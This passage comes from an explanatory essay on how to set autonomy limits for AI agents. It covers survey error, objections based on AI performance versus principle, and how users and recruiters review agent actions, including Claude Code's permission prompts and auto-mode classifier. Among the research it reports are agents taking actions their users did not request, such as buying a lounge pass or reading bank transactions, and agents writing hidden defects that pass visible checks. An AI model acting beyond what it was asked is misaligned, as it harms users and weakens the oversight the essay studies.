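The formula also gives some reason to trust the answers about the screening agent. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten Americans would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job. If people had misreported their view 15 per cent of the time, at least 15 per cent would have appeared to accept this, even if nobody did. Errors on this question must therefore have been rarer. This fits the kidney results, where people's answers were very stable on the choices nearly everyone agreed on.

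### Who wavers, and in which direction

The calculation assumes that every answer has the same chance of being wrong and that one person's error doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The kidney data cast doubt on the first assumption in two ways.

Error rates were about 1 per cent on questions where people agreed and 12 to 14 per cent on questions where they were divided. An error rate of 15 per cent may therefore be unusual when true support is 90 per cent. With an error rate of 1 per cent, true support of 90 per cent would be measured as 89 per cent and pass the threshold easily.

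Error rates also differ between people. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly stable on all six repeated pairs, while some did no better than 50 per cent on a divisive pair. These differences can change measured support if one side wavers more than the other. Suppose 90 of 100 people truly accept the agent, 10 don't, and 15 of the 100 answers are wrong. If the 10 objectors answer at random, five of the errors are theirs, and measured support is 90 − 10 + 5 = 85 per cent. If the objectors never waver, all 15 errors come from supporters, and measured support is 75 per cent. The agent passes the 80 per cent threshold only in the first case, although the average error rate is the same in both.

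Errors can also make a majority look like a minority. If 55 of 100 people accept the agent and they make 12 of the 15 errors, measured support is 55 − 12 + 3 = 46 per cent.

There is some evidence that inconsistent people's answers differ from other people's in a consistent direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied the human ratings that developers use to train AI models. In one dataset, people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests.

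This pattern may be partly due to arithmetic, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The same would be true in a survey about agents, where a person who answered "never" to every question, or "yes" to every question, would be perfectly stable. A regulator who discarded the unstable respondents would keep these people and lose many who were weighing each case. Measuring and reporting the instability is safer than filtering it out.

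Errors stop being independent when something pushes many people the same way. If newspapers report that an agent has emptied someone's account, respondents that week may all become more cautious, and surveying more of them won't correct for it. The layout of a survey can have a similar effect. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people chose between pairs of proposals for regulating AI and picked the one listed first 55.8 per cent of the time. The researchers had balanced the order of the proposals, so this bias cancelled out in their results. It would not cancel out in a survey that always listed "the agent asks first" above "the agent acts alone".

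### Answers without an opinion behind them

The correction for noise also assumes that each person has a true answer. Two old ideas from the social sciences, which Ghafouri and colleagues apply to AI, cast doubt on this.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political questions at different times were largely unrelated. He concluded that many of them had non-attitudes, meaning they had no opinion but answered anyway. People may do this to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues found an extreme example in ratings of AI conversations, where one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

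The other idea is that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people may choose option A over option B but give B the higher value when they rate the two separately. Choosing and rating can bring different considerations to mind. For example, a user choosing between two agents might pick the one that asks before every payment, because the comparison draws attention to the risk. When rating each agent separately, the same user might rate the other one higher after picturing a month of approval requests.

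These two kinds of answer should be treated differently. If someone has no view on whether an agent should dispute a charge, a "don't know" option would let them say so. Any other answer they give is no help in deciding where the limit should be. A constructed preference still carries some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks the same option in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference, which is worth counting. But that person's answers shouldn't be changed to a firm yes, because the hesitation is part of their view.

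Stable answers also don't guarantee that people understood the question as the researchers intended. Someone who wants an agent to do "a lot" of the bill-paying, and always takes that to mean preparing the payments, will give the same answer on every retest, even if the researchers meant something else. Ghafouri and colleagues note that finding such differences takes other methods, such as interviewing people about how they understood the question.

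### Steady totals and groups that swap places

Defenders of surveys can reply that a limit depends on the overall share of people who say yes, which may stay steady even when individuals change their answers, because people who switch from yes to no can cancel out those who switch from no to yes.

A recent retest of opinions about AI supports this. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,241 American adults interviewed in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. The correlation between their two answers about AI's impact on the country over the next ten years was 0.64, so the first answer accounted for only about 41 per cent of the variation in the second. Yet the share who expected a negative impact fell only from 42 to 39 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. The correlation covers only 1,089 of these people, and if the others were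 missing because they were unsure, it probably overstates how stable opinions were.

A steady total may still be wrong. If 15 per cent of supporters and 15 per cent of opponents gave the wrong answer by mistake, a survey would show true support of 90 per cent as about 78 per cent every time. Totals can also change quickly. Between the same two rounds of interviews, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's area rose from 49 to 61 per cent.

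A national total can hide large movements within groups, too. Rutgers found that in late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the figures were 44 and 56 per cent, while the total barely changed and stood at 46 per cent. (People outside the two parties must have had less confidence, or the total would have been higher.)

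Noise probably doesn't explain this, because it would have moved both parties towards 50 per cent, not past each other. Control of the White House changed between the surveys, and other opinions moved in a similar way. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found a reversal in views of the government's ability to regulate AI. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. The pattern also extends beyond AI. CCCR (2026), a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, compared answers from the same people since October 2024 and found that Democrats and Republicans had largely swapped their views of the economy.

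Confidence that AI will act in the public interest differs from a view about what an agent should be allowed to do alone, and more specific opinions may be less partisan. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. But if people's views on autonomy follow their general confidence, a limit based on a national total would have stayed the same over these two years, while one based on the answers of a strongly Democratic or Republican state could have changed even if residents had learned nothing new about the agent.

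### The missing retest

None of the main surveys about agents can show how stable its answers are. Wheeler and colleagues asked each person about a scenario once, with the questions always in the same order, so their data also can't show whether the order mattered. The control group in the Norwegian deliberative poll answered the same questions twice, but none of those questions asked how much the AI would do alone. Experiments on language have focused on broader opinions. For instance, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests whether describing AI in human terms affects people's views on topics such as responsibility for harm and loss of human control.

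For the screening agent, one study tests whether the answer format matters. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 American job seekers choose between two hiring systems, eight times each, and rate how acceptable each system was. The systems differed in features such as who made the decision and whether a rejected applicant could appeal. The choices and ratings ranked the features in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89 and no sign of the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found. But respondents gave the choice and the ratings together, which makes it easy to be consistent, and the study did not repeat the questions a week later.

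*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people were highly consistent within specific contexts when they decided which personal data an agent could use. Questions about autonomy might also get steadier answers if they specified the payee, the amount and what happens after a mistake. But agreement between similar requests doesn't show that people would give the same answer a month later, and the finding may not extend from letting an agent read a bank balance to letting it spend the money.

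A proper retest would not be expensive. A company could ask 300 people about payments above and below a proposed limit, then ask them again a few weeks later with the questions reordered and some reworded. If a quarter of people changed their answer to a question, the error rate would probably be between 12 and 19 per cent. That range is narrow enough to show whether an 80 per cent threshold is workable.

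The results would matter differently for the two agents. Each user of a bill-paying agent can set their own limit, so other people's answers can't offset a careless choice. The agent could ask the user to confirm the limit after a month. A screening agent's limit has to come from a group's answers. Changes in individual answers do less harm there, provided they don't mostly go in the same direction, but a swing like the partisan one could move the whole result. A regulator should therefore repeat the survey before making such a limit binding, preferably after a change of government.

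## What people believe about AI and what they object to on principle

Someone who gives the same answer on every retest may still be relying on an outdated belief about AI. Evidence about error rates can remove an objection to how well AI performs but not an objection on principle, and a single comfort rating may reflect both kinds of objection.

A simple model shows how they combine. Suppose a user accepts the agent if

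*b* − *q* × *h* − *v* > 0,

where *b* is the value of the time saved per bill, *q* is the chance of a wrong payment as the user sees it, *h* is the loss from a wrong payment, and *v* is what it is worth to the user to keep the decision. Priya and Tom both value the time at $0.50 and expect to lose $60 on a wrong payment after any refund. Priya thinks the agent gets one bill in 50 wrong, an expected loss of $1.20, and has no other objection. Tom correctly believes that the rate is one in 2,000, or $0.03 per bill, but would pay $1 to keep the decision. Both tell a survey that they are uncomfortable. If Priya learns the true rate, she changes her answer. Tom already knows it.

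Tom would drop his objection if the agent saved him enough time. Someone who thinks it is wrong for a machine to reject a job applicant may refuse no matter how large the benefit, and only this kind of objection is based fully on principle.

### Jobs the public would hand over

In *Performance or Principle*, a working paper from October 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tried to separate objections based on AI's performance from objections on principle. They surveyed 2,357 American adults on 940 occupations, using quotas to match the census. Participants rated each of their assigned occupations twice, once for present AI and once for AI that does the job better and more cheaply, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

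According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each participant saw the official titles and descriptions of ten randomly drawn occupations. For each one, they said whether, "given current capabilities", AI should assist workers with the core tasks and whether it should fully automate them. They then answered again, imagining AI that could "outperform humans in core tasks in this job" at a much lower cost.

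A majority supported automation by present AI in 30.0 per cent of the occupations, and by the imagined AI in 58.3 per cent. Friis and Riley conclude that resistance in most occupations is based on how well AI performs.

Friis and Riley also measured moral repugnance, the belief that using AI in a job is inherently wrong however well it performs. Participants rated seven statements, including "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines". Friis and Riley averaged the ratings into a score from 1 to 7 and classed an occupation as morally repugnant if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for its mean score was above the midpoint of 4.

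About 113 occupations, or 12 per cent, met this standard. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists scores of 5.91 for clergy, 5.86 for childcare workers, 5.64 for marriage and family therapists, and 5.62 for administrative law judges and similar hearing officers. File clerks had the lowest listed score, at 2.17.

In at least 30 per cent of occupations, most people did not support automation even by an imagined AI that was better and cheaper, but did not clearly find it repugnant either. Under present AI, 70 per cent of occupations lacked majority support. About 40 per cent of those gained it under the imagined AI. That left nearly 42 per cent of all occupations without a majority, yet only 12 per cent of all occupations counted as repugnant to automate. Some people may have been worried about unemployment, which a cheaper AI would make worse. Others may not have believed in the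 AI they were asked to imagine.

The wording also changed quality and cost together, so the rise from 30 to 58 per cent may be partly due to the lower price. Someone setting a limit for a screening agent would want to know whether quality or price mattered, because the employer gets the savings while applicants are the ones harmed by errors.

### From occupations to an agent's actions

An occupation is too broad a unit for an autonomy limit. A parent who finds AI repugnant in childcare may object to it comforting a crying toddler but not to it filling in an attendance sheet. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they gave to generative AI and why, and found that people would use it for some parts of their jobs but not others. One academic would use it to get the key points for a lecture but not to write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't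 be my contribution". Some reasons were about the AI's capability, such as inaccurate output, and others were about principle, such as dishonesty.

The results for AI as an assistant also suggest that people often object to AI replacing workers. Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports that 94 to 96 per cent of respondents in Friis and Riley's survey endorsed AI that supports human work. The figure may instead be a share of occupations, like the survey's other main results. If so, at most 6 per cent of occupations lacked majority support for AI assistance, and most people accepted it in at least half of the "repugnant" ones. People who object on principle to automating a job could then still accept an agent at level 1 or 2, where a human still does much of the work.

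The result for any single occupation is also uncertain. Each had about 25 ratings on average, so an occupation with true support of 45 per cent would show a majority in about three samples out of ten. Small samples also make it harder for an occupation to qualify as repugnant. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.8, an occupation would need a mean of about 4.7 for its whole confidence interval to be above 4. The 12 per cent in the repugnant group are the occupations with clear evidence of repugnance, and a larger survey would probably add more.

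People may misjudge how they would react to an AI they have never used. Some evidence contradicts the simplest forecast from the survey, which is that acceptance should grow as AI improves. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys from before and after the boom. Far fewer people in the later survey wanted AI to make decisions with a human stepping in only when necessary, except in hiring, where the share rose slightly from 17.7 to 20.1 per cent. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent in about a year.

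Neither result refutes Friis and Riley, who asked about AI that is better than people at a job, not better than last year's AI. People may have seen more of AI's mistakes as they used it more. But the results show that a company can't assume people will become more accepting of AI with each new model.

Repugnance may also fade for reasons unrelated to evidence. The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* predicts that more and more people will shrug off the changes AI brings without asking what they mean. It defends gut reactions as a worthy starting point for ethics, citing Leon Kass, who appealed to "the wisdom of repugnance" in arguing against human cloning. If the prediction is right, lower repugnance in a later survey could reflect habit rather than better judgement.

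### How much people know about AI

If many objections rest on beliefs, the accuracy of those beliefs matters. In the 2026 survey by Rutgers, 59 per cent of Americans said they understood the basics of how AI works. Respondents scored an average of 48 per cent when asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Daily users averaged 49 per cent, although 82 per cent of them said they understood the basics.

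A score of 48 per cent may be better than chance, even though tossing a coin would average 50 per cent. In the project's 2024 survey, respondents could also answer "not sure", and only correct answers earned points, according to Rutgers RAD Collaboratory's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S*. Five of the eight statements in that quiz were false, and five correct answers were enough for the "high knowledge" group, so someone who marked every statement as inaccurate would have qualified. If the 2026 quiz had a similar balance, part of the score measured scepticism.

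Comparing daily users with everyone else is more informative because both groups took the same quiz. Daily users were far more confident but hardly more accurate, so developers can't assume that their most active customers have better-informed views on how much an agent should do alone. These customers may still know things the quiz didn't cover, such as how often their own agent misreads an invoice.

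Learning more about AI could lead people to accept either more or less autonomy. A user who has never heard of forged invoices may trust a bill-paying agent too much. In the study by Mun and colleagues, people who used generative AI more often were more likely to want the proposed systems developed, but people who knew more about AI ethics were less likely to. Briefing people to correct false beliefs could therefore lead to a stricter limit.

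### Separating the belief from the value

Friis and Riley asked a conditional question: would you accept this if AI did it better? The condition is easy to understand but vague, since "better" could mean slightly fewer mistakes or almost none. The question also works only if people set aside what they believe about real AI. Researchers can check whether they did by asking afterwards how well they think such a system would actually perform.

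Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, asked about 9,000 Americans to choose between pairs of decision-makers, either for releasing defendants before trial or for granting loans. Some pairs included a human and an algorithm. Each profile gave the share of released defendants who committed a crime, or of loans that went unpaid. It also gave separate rates at which the decision-maker wrongly jailed white and minority people or wrongly denied them loans. With performance held equal, participants preferred humans on average, but this preference varied widely between people.

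Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to screening. Each hiring system in their experiment wrongly rejected 10, 20 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. Cutting the rate from 30 to 10 per cent made job seekers 28.5 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and having a human make the final decision made them about 27 points more likely to choose it. The stated rate applied to the whole system, including any human in it, so job seekers who believed it had no reason to expect the human to reduce wrongful rejections.

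The experiment also tested why applicants want to be able to appeal. Offering a human re-review raised the probability of choosing a system by 15.6 points on average. This effect hardly changed with the error rate, and the same was true of being able to ask for a human from the start. If an appeal mattered only because it corrects mistakes, it should have been worth much more in a system with three times as many of them. Wang and colleagues infer that applicants may value such procedures partly for their own sake, and that a performance standard can't replace a right that applicants can invoke.

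This inference is reasonable but not secure. Even the best system wrongly rejected one qualified applicant in ten, which leaves many mistakes for appeals to correct. Applicants may also have doubted that a company with a bad system would run a good appeal, which would cancel out the extra value of appealing when the system makes more errors. A further version with error rates of 1 per cent and zero, and a stated success rate for appeals, would help settle the question.

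Researchers can also ask for reasons, but the answers depend heavily on how they ask. Mun and colleagues had participants complete a sentence about when they would change their minds, such as "Lawyer AI should be developed if…". Participants mentioned how well the system works in 53.3 per cent of answers, its effects on society in 42.3 per cent and how people use it in 31.8 per cent. Almost nobody said that nothing would change their mind. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, most opponents of AI said their views would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial. In an earlier version of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses studied: art, companionship and legal work.

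The contrast probably comes partly from how the questions were asked, since an unfinished sentence prompts people to supply a condition and asking whether they would stand firm prompts them to say yes. The conditions people gave Mun and colleagues also concerned more than the AI's performance. One participant who supported an AI schoolteacher would oppose it if schools used it to replace teachers and save money.

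Opposition to AI may also depend less on the task than task-by-task surveys suggest. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that a single underlying attitude best explained people's views on all four uses. This is compatible with the wide range of Friis and Riley's scores, because people can agree that AI is more acceptable for filing than for preaching but differ in how hostile they are to both uses. A national survey might therefore rank tasks well, but the share of people who accept AI for any one task would depend on how many generally hostile people were in the sample.

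Many reasons people give for their views on AI contain both a belief and a value. One participant's reason in Mun and colleagues' study, "AI would lack empathy", includes a claim about what AI is like, though it sounds like a principle. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, by Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), 589 Americans judged a selection from 100 uses of AI and ways of treating it. Risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability together predicted very accurately how acceptable people found each one. Risk and benefit are largely matters of belief, unnaturalness is closer to a value, and accountability doesn't fit neatly into either category.

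*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) notes that when something goes wrong, people want to be able to question someone, get an explanation and hold a person responsible. Making a screening agent more accurate doesn't give a rejected job applicant anyone to question, but a law that made a named recruiter answer for every rejection might, even if the agent's error rate stayed the same.

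### Distrust as a reason

Users can have good reasons to doubt an agent, so developers shouldn't treat every doubt as ignorance they can clear up. When a user hears that an agent gets one bill in 2,000 wrong, the only source for that figure is often the company that sells the agent. The user can reasonably discount it, because the company has an interest in a low figure, chose how to measure it, and can change the agent afterwards.

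People may also distrust a company's motives rather than its agent's abilities. An agent could pay every bill correctly and still steer its user towards suppliers that pay the developer a commission. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, reports that Americans worried about the use of AI by companies they didn't trust, such as Facebook. Americans also had the lowest trust in their own government to regulate AI of any country surveyed, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026).

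Distrust might even explain results that look like objections on principle. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that distrust of unaccountable systems would produce the same pattern in their experiment as a concern for dignity. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, trust was the strongest predictor of how much people wanted to delegate. But a single trust rating can't separate doubts about an agent's competence from doubts about its maker.

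Distrust can be mistaken, and the partisan swing in confidence in AI suggests that some of it depends on who is in power. But evidence about the agent's accuracy is the wrong way to address distrust. Independent tests, a duty to refund losses and a ban on commissions would be more relevant. A survey could test whether these measures would be enough by describing the same agent, with the same error rate, under different owners and safeguards. If people accept the agent from their bank but not from an advertising company, they object to its owner rather than to its performance or to automation itself.

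### When a limit should expire

A limit based on objections to an AI's performance should have an expiry date or a test for lifting it. Otherwise the agent may still be asking for approval years after the reason has gone. Limits based on principle don't need either, because better performance doesn't address the objection. If people object to an AI hearing confessions because they think a priest should do it, a new model with a better score is no reason to ask them again. Legislators can reconsider the rule if people's values change.

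Most autonomy limits will rest on a mixture of beliefs about AI and objections on principle. Stating an agent's error rates in survey questions can show whether a test of the agent could ever lift a limit. For example, a survey could ask 100 people whether an agent that screens job applicants may send rejections without a recruiter's signature.

| Wrongful rejections per 1,000 qualified applicants | People who would accept |
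|---|---|
| 100 | 20 |
| 30 | 45 |
| 10 | 60 |
| 0 | 70 |

With an acceptance threshold of 60 per cent, the agent would pass once it wrongly rejected no more than 10 in 1,000. With a threshold of 75 per cent, it could never pass, because 30 people object even to a perfect agent. In general, if a share *p* refuses at zero errors, better performance can lift the limit only if

1 − *p* ≥ *t*,

where *t* is the acceptance threshold. The 30 objectors may include people who distrust the employer or don't believe in a perfect agent, so a regulator should ask about their reasons before calling the limit permanent.

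It is usually better to lift a limit on an agent when it passes a test than on a set date, because nobody knows in advance when the agent will be good enough. But someone needs a reason to run the test. An employer that wants to stop signing off on its screening agent's rejections of job applicants has one. A bank that keeps outside agents from moving its customers' money may not, because the limit also keeps out competitors. With an expiry date, the bank would have to justify the limit again. For the screening agent, the date should trigger a review rather than lift the limit automatically, because the applicants aren't responsible if nobody tested the agent.

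The test must also measure what people were worried about, because an agent with an acceptable average error rate could still wrongly reject mostly parents returning to work. Public preferences may be a poor guide here. In Bansak and Paulson's pretrial scenario, participants valued closing a 20-point gap between racial groups' rates of wrongful detention only as much as cutting both rates by three points. A regulator that followed these preferences would pass an agent with a large gap in return for a small overall improvement. The limit should return if an update makes the agent worse or fraudsters find a new way to deceive it.

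Companies that want looser limits have an incentive to treat every objection as a complaint about how well AI performs, while people who want to protect a job may gain from presenting their objection as one of principle. Friis and Riley found that the occupations where the public resists AI tend to pay more and disproportionately employ White and female workers. Permanent limits based on such objections could protect better-paid workers while file clerks and cashiers lose their jobs to automation.

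## What users do when an agent asks for approval

People who say they want an agent to ask first may behave differently once it starts asking. The largest body of evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic can see how often users approve the agent's actions, so its figures are evidence of revealed rather than stated preferences.

### How users supervise Claude Code

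Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. For those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops.)

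Anthropic infers that people gradually stop approving each step and watch the agent, intervening when needed. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found similar habits among 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, monitored it live or reviewed the result. But only 32 per cent of the interruptions in Claude Code were to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users' extra interruptions show that they were paying some attention, but not that they would have stopped a harmful action.

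The comparison may also exaggerate how much people change. It includes only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published the results in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent. The rise could be due to growing carelessness, better agents or a change in who still saw the prompts, since some users had already switched to auto mode. In that mode, users see far fewer prompts because a second AI model, a classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky.

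On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It said it did so mainly because the agent can work for longer without interruption and because the classifier caught more dangerous commands than people did. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for Claude Code in the terminal and in the VS Code editor.

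### Why users approve almost everything

Users might approve 97 per cent of prompts because they have learned from experience to trust the agent, because they are tired of being asked, or because nearly all the prompts are harmless. People who write code may also differ from other users. Different findings would count against each explanation.

| Explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
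| Trust earned by experience | Users approve just as readily after the agent becomes less reliable |
| Fatigue | Users catch no more dangerous requests after a break, or when they get fewer prompts |
| Harmless prompts | Users also approve planted requests that are clearly dangerous |
| An unusual population | Other people approve just as readily when an agent handles their own money |

The approval rate alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous prompts. Suppose 3 in every 100 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer rejects those three and approves the other 97. Someone who rejects 3 per cent of prompts at random has the same approval rate but, on average, approves 97 per cent of the dangerous ones.

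Most prompts are probably harmless, as Anthropic accepts. To test how people respond when one isn't, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. But unless people are several times more careful with their own work, many users would also approve a dangerous command.

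Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after too many prompts, explains part of this. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. But even early on, before they had much time to tire, they missed about five in six. Some prompts are also hard to judge, however alert the user is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of 290 problem reports to prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files.

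Users may pay less attention to approval requests later in a session because they have learned to expect harmless ones, rather than because they are tired. Fifty harmless requests in a row are some evidence that the next will be harmless, so paying less attention can be reasonable, even though it leads to mistakes on the rare dangerous request. A break should help a tired user but not one who has learned to expect no trouble.

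Users' expectations of an agent do seem to affect whether they catch its mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden defect that passed the visible checks. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had done one task correctly since that failure. These numbers are small, and overall, participants did no better on hidden defects after a visible failure than before one.

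In the same experiment, participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. They rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the cases they missed. People who knew more Python caught more defects, but those with more experience of AI agents did not. Experience may therefore make users more willing to let an agent work alone without making them better at noticing its mistakes.

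In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Just under half (47.7 per cent) said they read them carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time, though 76.6 per cent said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. If these answers are accurate, people are more careful with their own files than Anthropic's testers were with someone else's. But they may overestimate how carefully they read. Salerno and colleagues advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference.

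Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user prefers another approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors users catch. But it fits Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Someone with a bill-paying agent might similarly care about which bills it handles and how much it may spend in a month, but approve each payment without looking.

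Software workers were the largest occupational group in those sessions, and their habits may not carry over to paying household bills. A programmer can usually test the agent's code before release and restore an earlier version if it fails, but a payment to a fraudster is harder to reverse. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise.

### People with no software background

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 Americans from outside the software industry, who were more like the typical bill-payer. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions, went beyond what the user had requested.

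One group had to approve or refuse every action. A second group, of 35 people, first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money. This matches the surveys, in which people often say they want agents to ask first.

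When the agent asked people with standing rules about unrequested actions, they approved 67 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the group that decided on every action. Fatigue can't easily explain the difference, because the people with standing rules saw fewer prompts (about 11 on average, compared with 18). Selection may explain part of it, since anyone who had chosen "never" wasn't asked. But 60 per cent of the unrequested actions in the standing-rules group went ahead even when the count includes those the rules allowed or blocked automatically. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Participants reported feeling in control whichever system they used.

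Not every approval was a mistake. Everyone with a standing rule who was asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and some people may have wanted the lounge pass. Participants also had no real money at stake. But even among people who decided on every action, about a quarter of the outcomes that Yan could compare didn't match the preferences they had stated a few minutes earlier. Some of this mismatch is probably the ordinary inconsistency in people's answers when they are asked the same question twice.

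### Recruiters who review an AI's choices

Human review also seems to be a weak check on AI in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose three of five applicants to interview, with four minutes for each job. They chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations, or when the recommendations favoured neither group. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. Previous experience of hiring made no clear difference. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes followed them.

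Professionals may be no better at rejecting bad advice from an AI. According to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from one designed to be fair. In interviews and workshops, they often put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

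*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared candidate lists on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters' lists were fairer to men and women than those produced by AI alone, especially when the recruiters deliberated more. But these recruiters searched the database themselves, whereas a recruiter who only approves an agent's shortlist starts from the agent's choices. The result is therefore better evidence that human judgement helps at levels 1 and 2, where the human does much of the work, than that approval helps at level 4.

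More refusals aren't necessarily a sign of better review. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who seemed to make more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations made worse hires on average. According to the review, having a human in the loop is weak evidence of oversight unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system. A regulator could test a recruiter's oversight by planting a few qualified applicants among a screening agent's proposed rejections and counting how many the recruiter reinstates.

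### Being asked and being protected

About eight in ten people in the Global Dialogues survey wanted agents to ask first when the stakes are high, but a company can satisfy that wish, or a legal duty of human oversight, with a prompt that hardly anyone reads. In one survey cited by the University of Washington (2025), 80 per cent of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. If their reviewers behave like the participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, applicants could still lose out because of the AI's bias.

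The same could happen with bills. Suppose an agent proposes one wrong payment in every 2,000, and its user catches 13.6 per cent of the wrong ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands. Approval would then reduce the rate of wrong payments only to about one in 2,300. Users might do better because they know their own bills, but they would have to read 2,000 requests, on average, to find one mistake.

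Whether an automatic check is a good substitute for asking users depends on why they want to be asked. If they want errors caught, a classifier that stops 89 per cent of dangerous actions serves them better than a prompt they approve out of habit. But even a perfectly accurate classifier wouldn't satisfy people who want to make the decision themselves. The surveys that found support for approval mostly didn't distinguish between these reasons.

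Anthropic argues against rules requiring a human to approve every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit from looser rules, but the evidence on repeated prompts supports its argument. The argument is much weaker against occasional questions about large decisions, such as a $3,000 payment to a new payee. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that run a live service).

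### Using behaviour instead of surveys

Studying users' behaviour avoids some of the problems with surveys. Users respond to a particular request, with their own money or work at stake, after seeing what the agent can do, whereas hardly anyone in the Consumer Reports survey had used such an agent. A developer might learn from its records that users nearly always approve water bill payments but often stop payments to new payees, and set the default limit accordingly.

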